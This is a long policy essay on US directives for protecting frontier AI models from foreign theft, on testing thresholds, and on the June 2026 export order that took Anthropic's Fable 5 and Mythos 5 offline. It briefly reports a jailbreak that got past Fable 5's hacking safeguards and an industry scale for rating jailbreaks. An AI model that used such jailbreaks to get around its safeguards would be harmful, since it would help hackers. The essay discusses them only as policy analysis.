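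Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET, took NSM-25 to mean that the government saw AI companies as a strategic asset, and that the country could lose a technical, economic and military advantage if it failed to protect them. Her colleague Sam Bresnick pointed out that Biden hadn't named any military uses that need the best models. The clearest candidates, decision-making and logistics, were largely unproven, and NSM-25 left out the smaller models that run on drones. Pentagon systems have since come to rely on frontier models, which partly answers Bresnick's objection, but there is still little evidence that a better model gives an armed force a broad advantage.

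### What section 3.2 told agencies to do

Section 3.2 of NSM-25, on foreign spying, begins with a finding that other governments "almost certainly" want to obtain American advances in AI and use them for their own national security. In American intelligence reports, "almost certainly" usually means a probability of at least 95%. Biden named no country, but he listed methods that competitors had used before: research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced hacking. As an example of how exposed the industry was, Allen and Goldston cite a 2022 theft from NVIDIA, in which a criminal group without the resources of a state took chip designs, source code, and the usernames and passwords of more than 71,000 employees.

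The earliest deadline was for a review of intelligence priorities. The American government ranks what it wants its intelligence agencies to find out, and the ranking affects where they send money and staff. Biden gave the National Security Council's staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to review the ranking and recommend changes that would help agencies identify foreign threats to AI companies and related industries such as chipmaking.

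The intelligence office also had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. These points might include a factory that makes an essential chip, or a software supplier whose updates run inside a data center. Agencies then had to keep reducing the risks, which included sabotage as well as theft.

Biden also addressed spying that looks like ordinary business. A foreign government may require a company to hand over technology, or to keep its data in the country, as a condition of doing business there. An investor may buy a stake in a startup to learn its secrets. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign deals for security risks, though it can do nothing about hackers. Biden told it to consider whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to knowledge of how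 to build or use powerful AI, including training techniques, algorithmic improvements and hardware advances. This covered the methods that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect even sooner than weights. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, expected closer scrutiny of AI deals and more blocked ones.

### The "top-tier intelligence priority"

The public text of NSM-25 doesn't make collection on competitors' operations against American AI companies "a top-tier intelligence priority", though the memorandum is often remembered for doing so. That description appears in the White House's fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024). Sullivan used the same phrase in his speech and said it would mean more resources and personnel. Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) then attributed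 the designation to the memorandum.

In the public text, Biden ordered only a review of priorities, with recommendations. The fact sheet also describes an order to give developers timely counterintelligence information, but section 3.2 provides only for "appropriate Government assistance" where necessary. Biden may have set the top-tier ranking in the classified annex, which officials said mainly dealt with adversary threats. The fact sheet is good evidence of what his administration intended, but not of exactly what he ordered.

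### Critical technical artifacts and frontier models

NSM-25 introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for the information most worth stealing from an AI developer, which "would substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using the model's capabilities" if someone else had it. Biden specified that these artifacts include a trained model's weights and sometimes training data and code. He added that future kinds of AI might depend on different artifacts, which the term could also cover.

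This definition measures how much a thief would save, which is part of what a threshold for theft must reflect. But it would cover almost any expensive closed model, even one that is two years old, because it doesn't compare the stolen model with what the thief could download for free. It helps a company decide which files to protect, but not which of its models need the most protection.

Biden's definition of a frontier model is more useful for that. It covers "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", as judged by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall ability. The definition doesn't depend on a dangerous skill or an amount of training compute, and an old model stops qualifying as better ones appear, much as it would under China's top-ten test.

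The word "near" is the weak point, because which models count as frontier models depends on how it is defined. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Epoch's capability index with 162.5, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.7. A cutoff of three points below the leader would have included GPT-5.5 Pro but not GPT-5.5, while a five-point cutoff would have included both.

Public benchmarks also don't cover models that a developer hasn't released. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, calls the theft of such models the real risk to American interests. The phrase "similar assessments" would have let a company's private tests count, but Biden didn't require companies to run such tests or share the results.

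### General capability for protection, hazards for testing

Biden used both kinds of test in the same document. In section 3.2, on protection from spies, he told agencies to protect the whole American AI industry because it gave the country a lead, and he named no dangerous skill for them to look for.

In section 3.3, on safety, Biden told the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, before their public release. Testers would check whether a model could help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. He assigned classified tests of hacking ability to the NSA and tests of nuclear risk to the Energy Department.

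The two approaches overlapped somewhat. Biden had defined frontier models by their general ability, so the institute would use general ability to choose which models to test. He also asked it to develop or recommend benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning, on the grounds that general ability might affect national security. Those benchmarks could have formed the basis of a general-capability threshold, but he didn't tie any score to a level of protection.

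NSM-25 used overall benchmark performance as its measure but set no threshold score and no consequence for crossing one. It gave companies no score at which to move from SL3 to SL4, and Biden placed no security duties on them. He accepted most of the 2024 argument's premises but did not adopt its conclusion that weights need state-grade security.

This did little harm to the counterintelligence work itself, because an agency that learns of a plot against an AI company can warn it regardless of how well the company's models score, and an unnecessary warning wastes very little effort. A trigger matters more when the help is expensive and agencies have to choose who gets it.

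### What replaced NSM-25

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Most of NSPM-11 is about getting the newest models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly and preventing vendors from switching them off. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), blamed NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors, but didn't criticize its measures against foreign spies.

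Section 4(c) covers protection. Trump gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies that would help secure America's "most cutting-edge AI technologies", including from distillation. He suggested that these might involve:

- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems
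- help with vetting staff
- joint research on security that companies can't do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centers
- technical support like that for defense contractors.

Several of these would help with problems that a company aiming for SL5 can't easily solve alone, such as vetting staff well enough to keep out a top intelligence agency. Protecting data centers matters too, since they have recently become more attractive targets in times of tension, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). NSPM-11 is therefore potentially more useful to a company's security team than NSM-25. But Trump wrote that the partnerships "may" include these kinds of help, so agencies don't have to provide any particular one, and he set no budget for them.

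NSPM-11 also refers to "the most advanced frontier models" without defining a frontier model. It defines 11 terms, including "steerability" and "chain of command", but not "most cutting-edge". Officials could apply that phrase to model weights, training methods or a new chip. The lack of a definition lets them help protect a secret model that has no public scores, but leaves them with little guidance if several companies want help and there is only enough for one.

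### The two memoranda compared

| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of theft | Research collaborations, investment, insiders, hacking, forced technology transfer | Distillation is the only one it names |
| Intelligence work | Review priorities within 90 days to identify threats to American AI | Prioritize collection on foreign AI that threatens the United States |
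| Supply chain | List weak points within 180 days, then reduce the risks | A general aim of resilience, with no list |
| Foreign investment | Consider whether a deal gives access to AI secrets | No instruction |
| Help for companies | "Appropriate" assistance where necessary | Partnerships with willing companies within 120 days |
| What to protect | The AI industry, including critical technical artifacts such as weights | The "most cutting-edge AI technologies", undefined |
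| Frontier model | Near the best on overall benchmarks | Uses the term without defining it |
| Testing | Voluntary tests for specific hazards, plus general benchmarks | Standard methods for testing AI used in national security |
| Security level or numerical trigger | None | None |
| Classified annex | Issued with the memorandum | Due within 90 days |

In their instructions on intelligence, Biden wanted agencies to watch foreign spies who target American AI, while Trump told them to study foreign AI itself. Agencies can do both, and Trump may tell them to in his classified annex. Trump asked for information on foreign AI that threatens "economic security, and strategic competitiveness" as well as national security. This reasoning is about general capability, because a foreign model could threaten America's economic position without having any dangerous skill.

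Trump also kept a division similar to Biden's between protecting AI and testing it. NSPM-11 protects AI for its overall value, while Executive Order 14409, which he signed three days earlier, sets up tests for hacking ability. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can still ask about AI secrets when it reviews a deal, but NSPM-11 doesn't direct it to.

### How agencies carried out the orders

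Biden's 90-day deadline fell on January 22, 2025, two days after he left office, and the 180-day deadline fell on April 22. The American Institute of Physics noted that most of the work would be up to the next administration. Shaw expected the White House to finish its review of intelligence priorities before the inauguration. He also thought Trump would probably keep the measures against foreign threats, since both parties supported them.

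Trump revoked the executive order that had called for NSM-25 and told officials to review everything the government had done under that order. But he had not rescinded NSM-25 itself by April 2025, according to WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration's AI Regulatory Approach* (2025). The memorandum remained formally in force for 19 months, more than 16 of them under Trump.

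It is hard to tell what agencies did in that time because intelligence priorities are classified and Biden had asked agencies to send their progress reports to the president. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET warned at the outset that the AI Safety Institute lacked the money and staff for its new tasks, but much larger agencies were responsible for the counterintelligence work.

NSPM-11 required the annex by September 3, 2026, and the partnerships by October 3. Much of the public evidence concerns the government's access to models. In Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (August 2026), NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba described many conversations with frontier companies. He didn't name the companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. In September the NSA, FBI and CISA published their warning about Chinese distillation. Sharing threat information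 this way fits section 4(c), though the agencies might have done it without the memorandum.

The partnerships run through the NSA's AI Security Center, now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center* because the administration calls all AI "super intelligence." The center aims to protect AI models from theft, but its stated mission covers national security systems and the defense industry. An AI company that sells to the Pentagon would fit that mission better than one that doesn't, even if the second company had the more valuable model.

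Outside estimates of the leading companies' security hardly changed between early 2024 and late 2026. The estimates are too rough to show whether either memorandum worked, but they suggest that neither has yet brought the companies close to state-grade security.

### Whether companies will want the help

Vinh Nguyen, a former head of responsible AI at the NSA, broadly favors NSPM-11. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, he explains that the government depends on models it can't build itself, so it has to find other ways to influence the companies that make them. It can offer them contracts and help with security, and end the contracts of those that don't meet its terms. He wants Congress to write the memo's main elements into law.

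A company may be reluctant to reveal its weaknesses to an agency that also negotiates with it over how to use its models. After Anthropic refused to relax some of its restrictions on military use, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which led to a lawsuit. A company in that position might hesitate to let officials vet its staff or inspect its data centers. The dispute didn't end all cooperation, however. Defense One cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally.

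Critics of NSPM-11 have mostly objected to how the government might use AI. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Michael Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the safeguards. That distrust could also affect the partnerships with AI companies, because the companies would be giving the government information about their employees and security.

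Voluntary help also leaves companies with a weak incentive to spend enough. In the earlier example of a $30 billion SL5 facility, the country would want a 91% chance of having it ready in time, but a company that bore 5% of the loss from a theft would accept 32%. If the government paid half the cost of having the facility ready early, the company would aim for 49%. The company would choose the country's target only if the government paid about 95% of that cost.

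## Deciding when general capability justifies state intervention

If companies still don't guard their models well enough after a government offers help, the government can test models before release, require licenses, restrict exports, or take over the most important work itself. Officials need far better evidence for a takeover than for a warning, because a mistaken takeover could damage an industry for years, while a mistaken warning wastes a little of a company's time.

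| Action | Evidence it needs | Criteria it needs | Legal authority in the United States | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and warnings | A plausible threat to the company | Almost none | Agencies already have it | Wasted effort |
| Voluntary testing | A sign that the model is near the frontier | A rough rule for choosing models | The company's consent | A short delay |
| License before release | Tests of the finished model | A published threshold, a deadline and a right of appeal | Probably a new law | Lost sales and a shorter lead |
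| Export control | Harm from foreign use, and no equal model abroad | A description that exporters can apply themselves | Existing law for transfers, disputed for online access | Lost foreign customers and trust |
| Government-run project | A large speed-up in research that companies can't protect, even with help | Rules on who takes part, who is in charge and when it ends | A new law and a very large budget | Very hard to undo |

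A law requiring a company to secure its model's weights to a set standard would be a stronger intervention than voluntary testing and a weaker one than licensing. The company could still sell the model, so an official who set the standard too high would waste the company's money but wouldn't keep customers from using the model.

Licensing is an odd way to protect a lead, because the lead shrinks while the model awaits approval. Suppose an American model is six months ahead of its rivals and officials take a month to approve it. If nobody can use the model in the meantime, the country loses a sixth of its lead. The delay is justified only if the review cuts the chance of losing the whole lead to theft by about 17 percentage points. With the 2% monthly chance of theft assumed earlier, the chance over a full year is about 22%, so one review would have to remove more than three-quarters of a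 year's risk. It couldn't do that, because a spy can steal the weights from a data center whether or not the model is on sale. Licensing makes more sense for a hazard such as hacking, where releasing the model gives customers the dangerous skill.

### The hacking test in Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to choose the point at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Developers can ask for a decision on a model they are still building, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Their participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in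 that part of it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Trump's test for a "frontier model" is a hazard threshold, although the term suggests general ability. A model that could do most of a bank's work but couldn't break into its computers would not qualify. Trump's reasons were broader than the test, since he also wanted to stop adversaries from stealing American intellectual property and wrote of enhancing "our global AI dominance".

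Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train their models for it, but also prevents them from running it themselves and planning for the result. A general-capability index would need secret questions too, but its threshold could be public.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Trump left officials to define "covered frontier model" later. It says gaps in coverage are likely if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that, although the policy is meant partly to prevent theft, federal systems holding details of models and cyber threats could attract attackers.

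### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing the executive order, the Trump administration took much stronger action. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials on June 11 and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also said he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

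The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter shortly after 5 p.m. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's terms. Anthropic needed a license to send either model to any country or give any foreign person access, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

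Because the order applied to foreign persons, it was far broader than a ban on foreign sales. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees and its foreign customers in America. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

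### The government's account and the company's

Officials gave several reasons, mostly anonymously. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. A senior official said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic hadn't taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Multiple sources said the government had told the company that this release would be the first test case for the new executive order.

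Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government gave only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

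The two sides also disagreed about what the jailbreak could do. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its claim is specific enough for someone with Amazon's report to check.

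If Anthropic is right, the skill in question was below the lower bound in the supercomputer studies, and anyone could get it from another model, including one that American export controls don't reach. Restricting Fable 5 would then have done very little to keep that skill from foreign hackers.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later defended the order before Congress. According to S&P Global, he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Anthropic says researchers from that center tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That assessment makes the government's case harder to follow, although strong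 safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

Officials may also have worried about who already had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the same report, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. An export order would make more sense as a response to concern about access than to concern about one jailbreak.

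Other people suspected a grudge, since the Pentagon and Anthropic were already in court over military use of the company's models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as if it were a weapon.

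### The disputed legal basis

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

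The military intelligence rule doesn't fit the order well. Harvard Law Review notes that the rule covers a defined set of countries, whereas Lutnick applied his restrictions to foreigners from every country, and that he didn't explain which intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

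Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export is even less certain. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export bureau advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if they didn't transfer the underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws about transfers to cover mere use.

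Lawyers disagreed about how serious these problems were. An article in Lawfare found at least a plausible legal framework for the order, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". The order was broader than earlier ones, but its form wasn't new. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends companies private letters of this kind, known as "is-informed" letters, about chip sales to particular Chinese customers.

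Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit didn't resolve whether Lutnick had the authority he claimed.

The provision on emerging technologies matters more for a general-capability threshold than the one on military intelligence, because it isn't tied to a particular weapon or user. A future administration might argue that a model is "essential to national security" because of its overall economic and military value. But under the same section of the law, officials must consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology and whether controls would limit its spread, so the case for controlling a model would be weak if rivals could match it within months.

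### Withdrawal and approval by request

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the interruption at 18 days.

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but Fox Business couldn't establish what had changed officials' minds. According to DW, Lutnick's letter said that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it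 also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, and computing power for joint research.

On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, because companies now know what may follow if they decline a request. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

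### Acting without published criteria

The government sent its letter about a day after Jassy's call. If the jailbreak really had let anyone use the model to hack at an expert level, waiting for a long hearing could have allowed serious harm. The need for speed is the best argument for letting officials act before they have published detailed rules.

Anthropic didn't know exactly what it had to fix, and its competitors couldn't tell whether their own models might be next. Customers lost a product they had built their work around. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the message to other countries was not to build their future on American AI. Without criteria, outsiders couldn't tell whether the decision was about security or retaliation, and nobody could use it as a guide to the next one, even if it was sound.

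These problems can be fixed fairly simply, without a slow process. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department state publicly what threat it is addressing, what a company must do to resolve it, and how likely other models are to face the same restrictions. The Center for American Progress would let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Officials could then act within a day, but would have to justify their decision soon afterward.

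Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have also started drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It rates how far a jailbreak takes users beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's tests, the June jailbreak would score low on the first measure. A government could adopt a scale like this, but it would want someone other than the developers to do the scoring.

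### Why general capability would be harder to fix

The June order is little guide to when general capability justifies intervention. The reported concerns were jailbreaks, hacking and foreign access, and nobody in government argued that Fable 5 was too economically valuable for foreigners to use. In the order, Lutnick restricted whom Anthropic could serve but didn't tell it to guard the weights better against theft.

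The solution that ended the dispute also wouldn't work for general capability. Anthropic could block one kind of request and leave the rest of the model available. If officials had objected to a model because it was good at accounting, engineering and research, the company could only have satisfied them by making it less useful. The restriction would have had to last until rivals caught up, and the country would have lost much of the economic benefit in the meantime.

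A general-capability trigger therefore suits measures that protect a model's weights while customers keep using it, but it is a poor reason to take the model off the market.

### The charge that security talk creates the race

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating AI as a matter of national security at all. It draws on securitization theory, which studies how an issue comes to justify extraordinary measures when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the relevant audience accepts this. In the essay's example, bombing a foreign power plant because its pollution kills ten people a year across the border would seem insane, but bombing a site that had launched a missile and killed five people might seem reasonable, so the number of deaths alone doesn't explain the difference.

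The essay relies on a 2023 study by Nathan Sears of how great powers dealt with ten possible threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer. Where leaders put their own nation's survival first, they tended to compete instead of restraining each other. For example, early plans for international control of atomic energy gave way to the arms race. Efforts to protect the ozone layer and limit biological weapons were more successful because more leaders saw a shared danger.

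One essay counts 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity" in Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness. It argues that Aschenbrenner helps create the dangerous world he claims to describe, because leaders who believe their country's survival depends on reaching AGI first will race even without a serious competitor, and will find it very hard to slow down later.

The word counts measure Aschenbrenner's emphasis but not his influence. Ten cases are also too few to separate the effects of language from those of real rivalry, since leaders may talk about national survival because a rival already threatens it. China's draft export controls and the distillation campaigns suggest that American essays alone didn't create the competition.

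Events in 2026 partly support the objection. Axios reported that Trump delayed an earlier version of his executive order because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. But his officials then used national security powers to hold back a leading model. This is consistent with the essay's prediction that there will be less racing when people see the AI itself as the threat, as officials did with Mythos's hacking ability. The objection applies more strongly to a general-capability threshold than to a hazard threshold, because a general-capability threshold directs attention to what a rival might gain.

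### Free speech and licenses for weights

The First Amendment may limit the American government's power to restrict the publication of model weights. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly work as instructions for a machine. Another article in Lawfare argues nearly the opposite, that language models are models of expression and so have a clear claim to the strongest protection for speech.

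The closest precedent is the government's attempt to license exports of encryption software in the 1990s. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules. That history doesn't settle whether model weights, which hardly anyone can read, are also protected speech.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The system would need clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. These protections would also have answered most of Anthropic's complaints in June, whether or not the Constitution protects its model.

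If courts treated weights as speech, a general-capability threshold would be harder to defend than a hazard threshold. The government would probably have to show that publishing a particular file would cause serious and fairly immediate harm. Help with a biological weapon might meet that test, but faster economic growth in China probably wouldn't. The free-speech objection is much weaker against a duty to guard weights that a company already wants to keep secret, because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

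### Resilience as an alternative to control

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to the assumption that controlling models is the main way to manage their effects. They sort views of AI by two questions: whether it could transform society, and whether human institutions will limit its effects. Many AI executives expect a transformation but pay little attention to what might slow it. People who defend existing institutions spot obstacles well but often want to preserve those obstacles.

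Kapoor and colleagues expect both rapid progress and serious bottlenecks. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. They also ask whether regulators could make testing faster. By the same reasoning, a government worried about national advantage might get more from removing obstacles to using AI than from guarding a model.

They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses beyond making models safe and keeping them from spreading. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and disruption, the most neglected of these. Trump's executive order includes a good deal of resilience work. In it, he told agencies to strengthen their own computer systems and set up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws. The official who wanted Mythos locked down until the government was ready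 was treating control as a way to gain time to build resilience.

Resilience works well against hacking, because fixing a software flaw protects the owner from every attacker who would have used it. It offers less protection if a rival steals an automated researcher and uses it to overtake the model's owner. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that automated researchers are close. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. These results may still be compatible with Anthropic's claim to have met its threshold for automated research, because a model could greatly speed up a team's work without being able to write a good paper by itself. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models.

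### The case for acting before a proven harm

Supporters of early action reply that a government can't wait until a model has done damage. That is a strong argument for starting early on security, which takes years to build, but a weaker one for blocking a release, because a government can order that in a day, as Lutnick did.

They also argue that companies can't resist states alone, as RAND did about top-priority operations. But this justifies sharing intelligence and helping with security more than it justifies control. A company that needs help against spies may still be able to manage its own research.

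Governments already protect broad industrial strengths without identifying a specific weapon. China restricts exports of solar and battery technology, and the United States reviews foreign investment in sensitive companies. General economic value can therefore be a legitimate reason for state action. But these precedents mostly concern transfers that a company wants to make. Restrictions can also easily outlast their purpose, as supercomputer controls did.

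### The bills and the September accord

Members of Congress have proposed rules that would give future interventions a clearer basis, but none of the leading bills had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals include Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

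These proposals seem to combine the two kinds of threshold. Officials can use a general term such as "advanced" to choose which models to examine, then decide which of them to block based on danger. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, goes further toward a general trigger because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The White House accord of September 29, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump, includes duties that don't depend on a model's general or specific capabilities. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and could include protection for model weights.

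### A government-run project

The most far-reaching proposal is for the government to take charge of building AGI. The congressional commission's call for a program like the Manhattan Project was mostly about funding and speed. Aschenbrenner went further and, by Dubach's summary, expects the state to absorb the leading companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028, although he calls himself a believer in the private sector. He suggested that the arrangement might be more like the Pentagon's relationship with a contractor such as Lockheed Martin than outright state ownership.

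His main reasons for a national project are security and control. It could use government vetting and secure sites, and he thinks elected leaders, rather than the head of a startup, should command something as powerful as superintelligence. He answers fears about abuse by pointing out that American "checks and balances have held for over 200 years".

The June order is a reason to doubt that answer. Officials shut down a product without giving reasons while their colleagues were in court with its maker, and the models returned before a court had settled whether the order was legal. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration secretly granting one political party early access before an election. If the government ran the only leading project, no rival company could offer the other party an equally good model.

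A national project could also make the country less secure in other ways. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect a threatened rival to sabotage a project that seems about to give one country superintelligence, and a single official project would be an obvious target. The project might also drive away talent. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, told followers that the June order alone would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home. A project that required security clearances would probably drive away more of these researchers.

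*Against Aschenbrenner* adds that a national project would close off better options, such as an international pause or a shared international project. Leaders who have spent enormous sums on winning a race are unlikely to stop halfway. Aschenbrenner might reply that a democracy with a secure lead could slow down near the end and still stay ahead. That depends on the lead being long and on leaders being willing to give up some of it for safety.

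A government should take over an AI developer only if there is evidence both that its model greatly speeds up research and that the developer couldn't protect the model even with government help. Anthropic says it has met a threshold that a doubling in the pace of AI progress would satisfy, which is some evidence of a large speed-up. But no company has yet tried to reach SL5 with serious public money and official vetting. A government could build a secure data center and let companies train their most valuable models there while staying in charge of the work. If that failed to keep spies out, the case for a national project would be much stronger.
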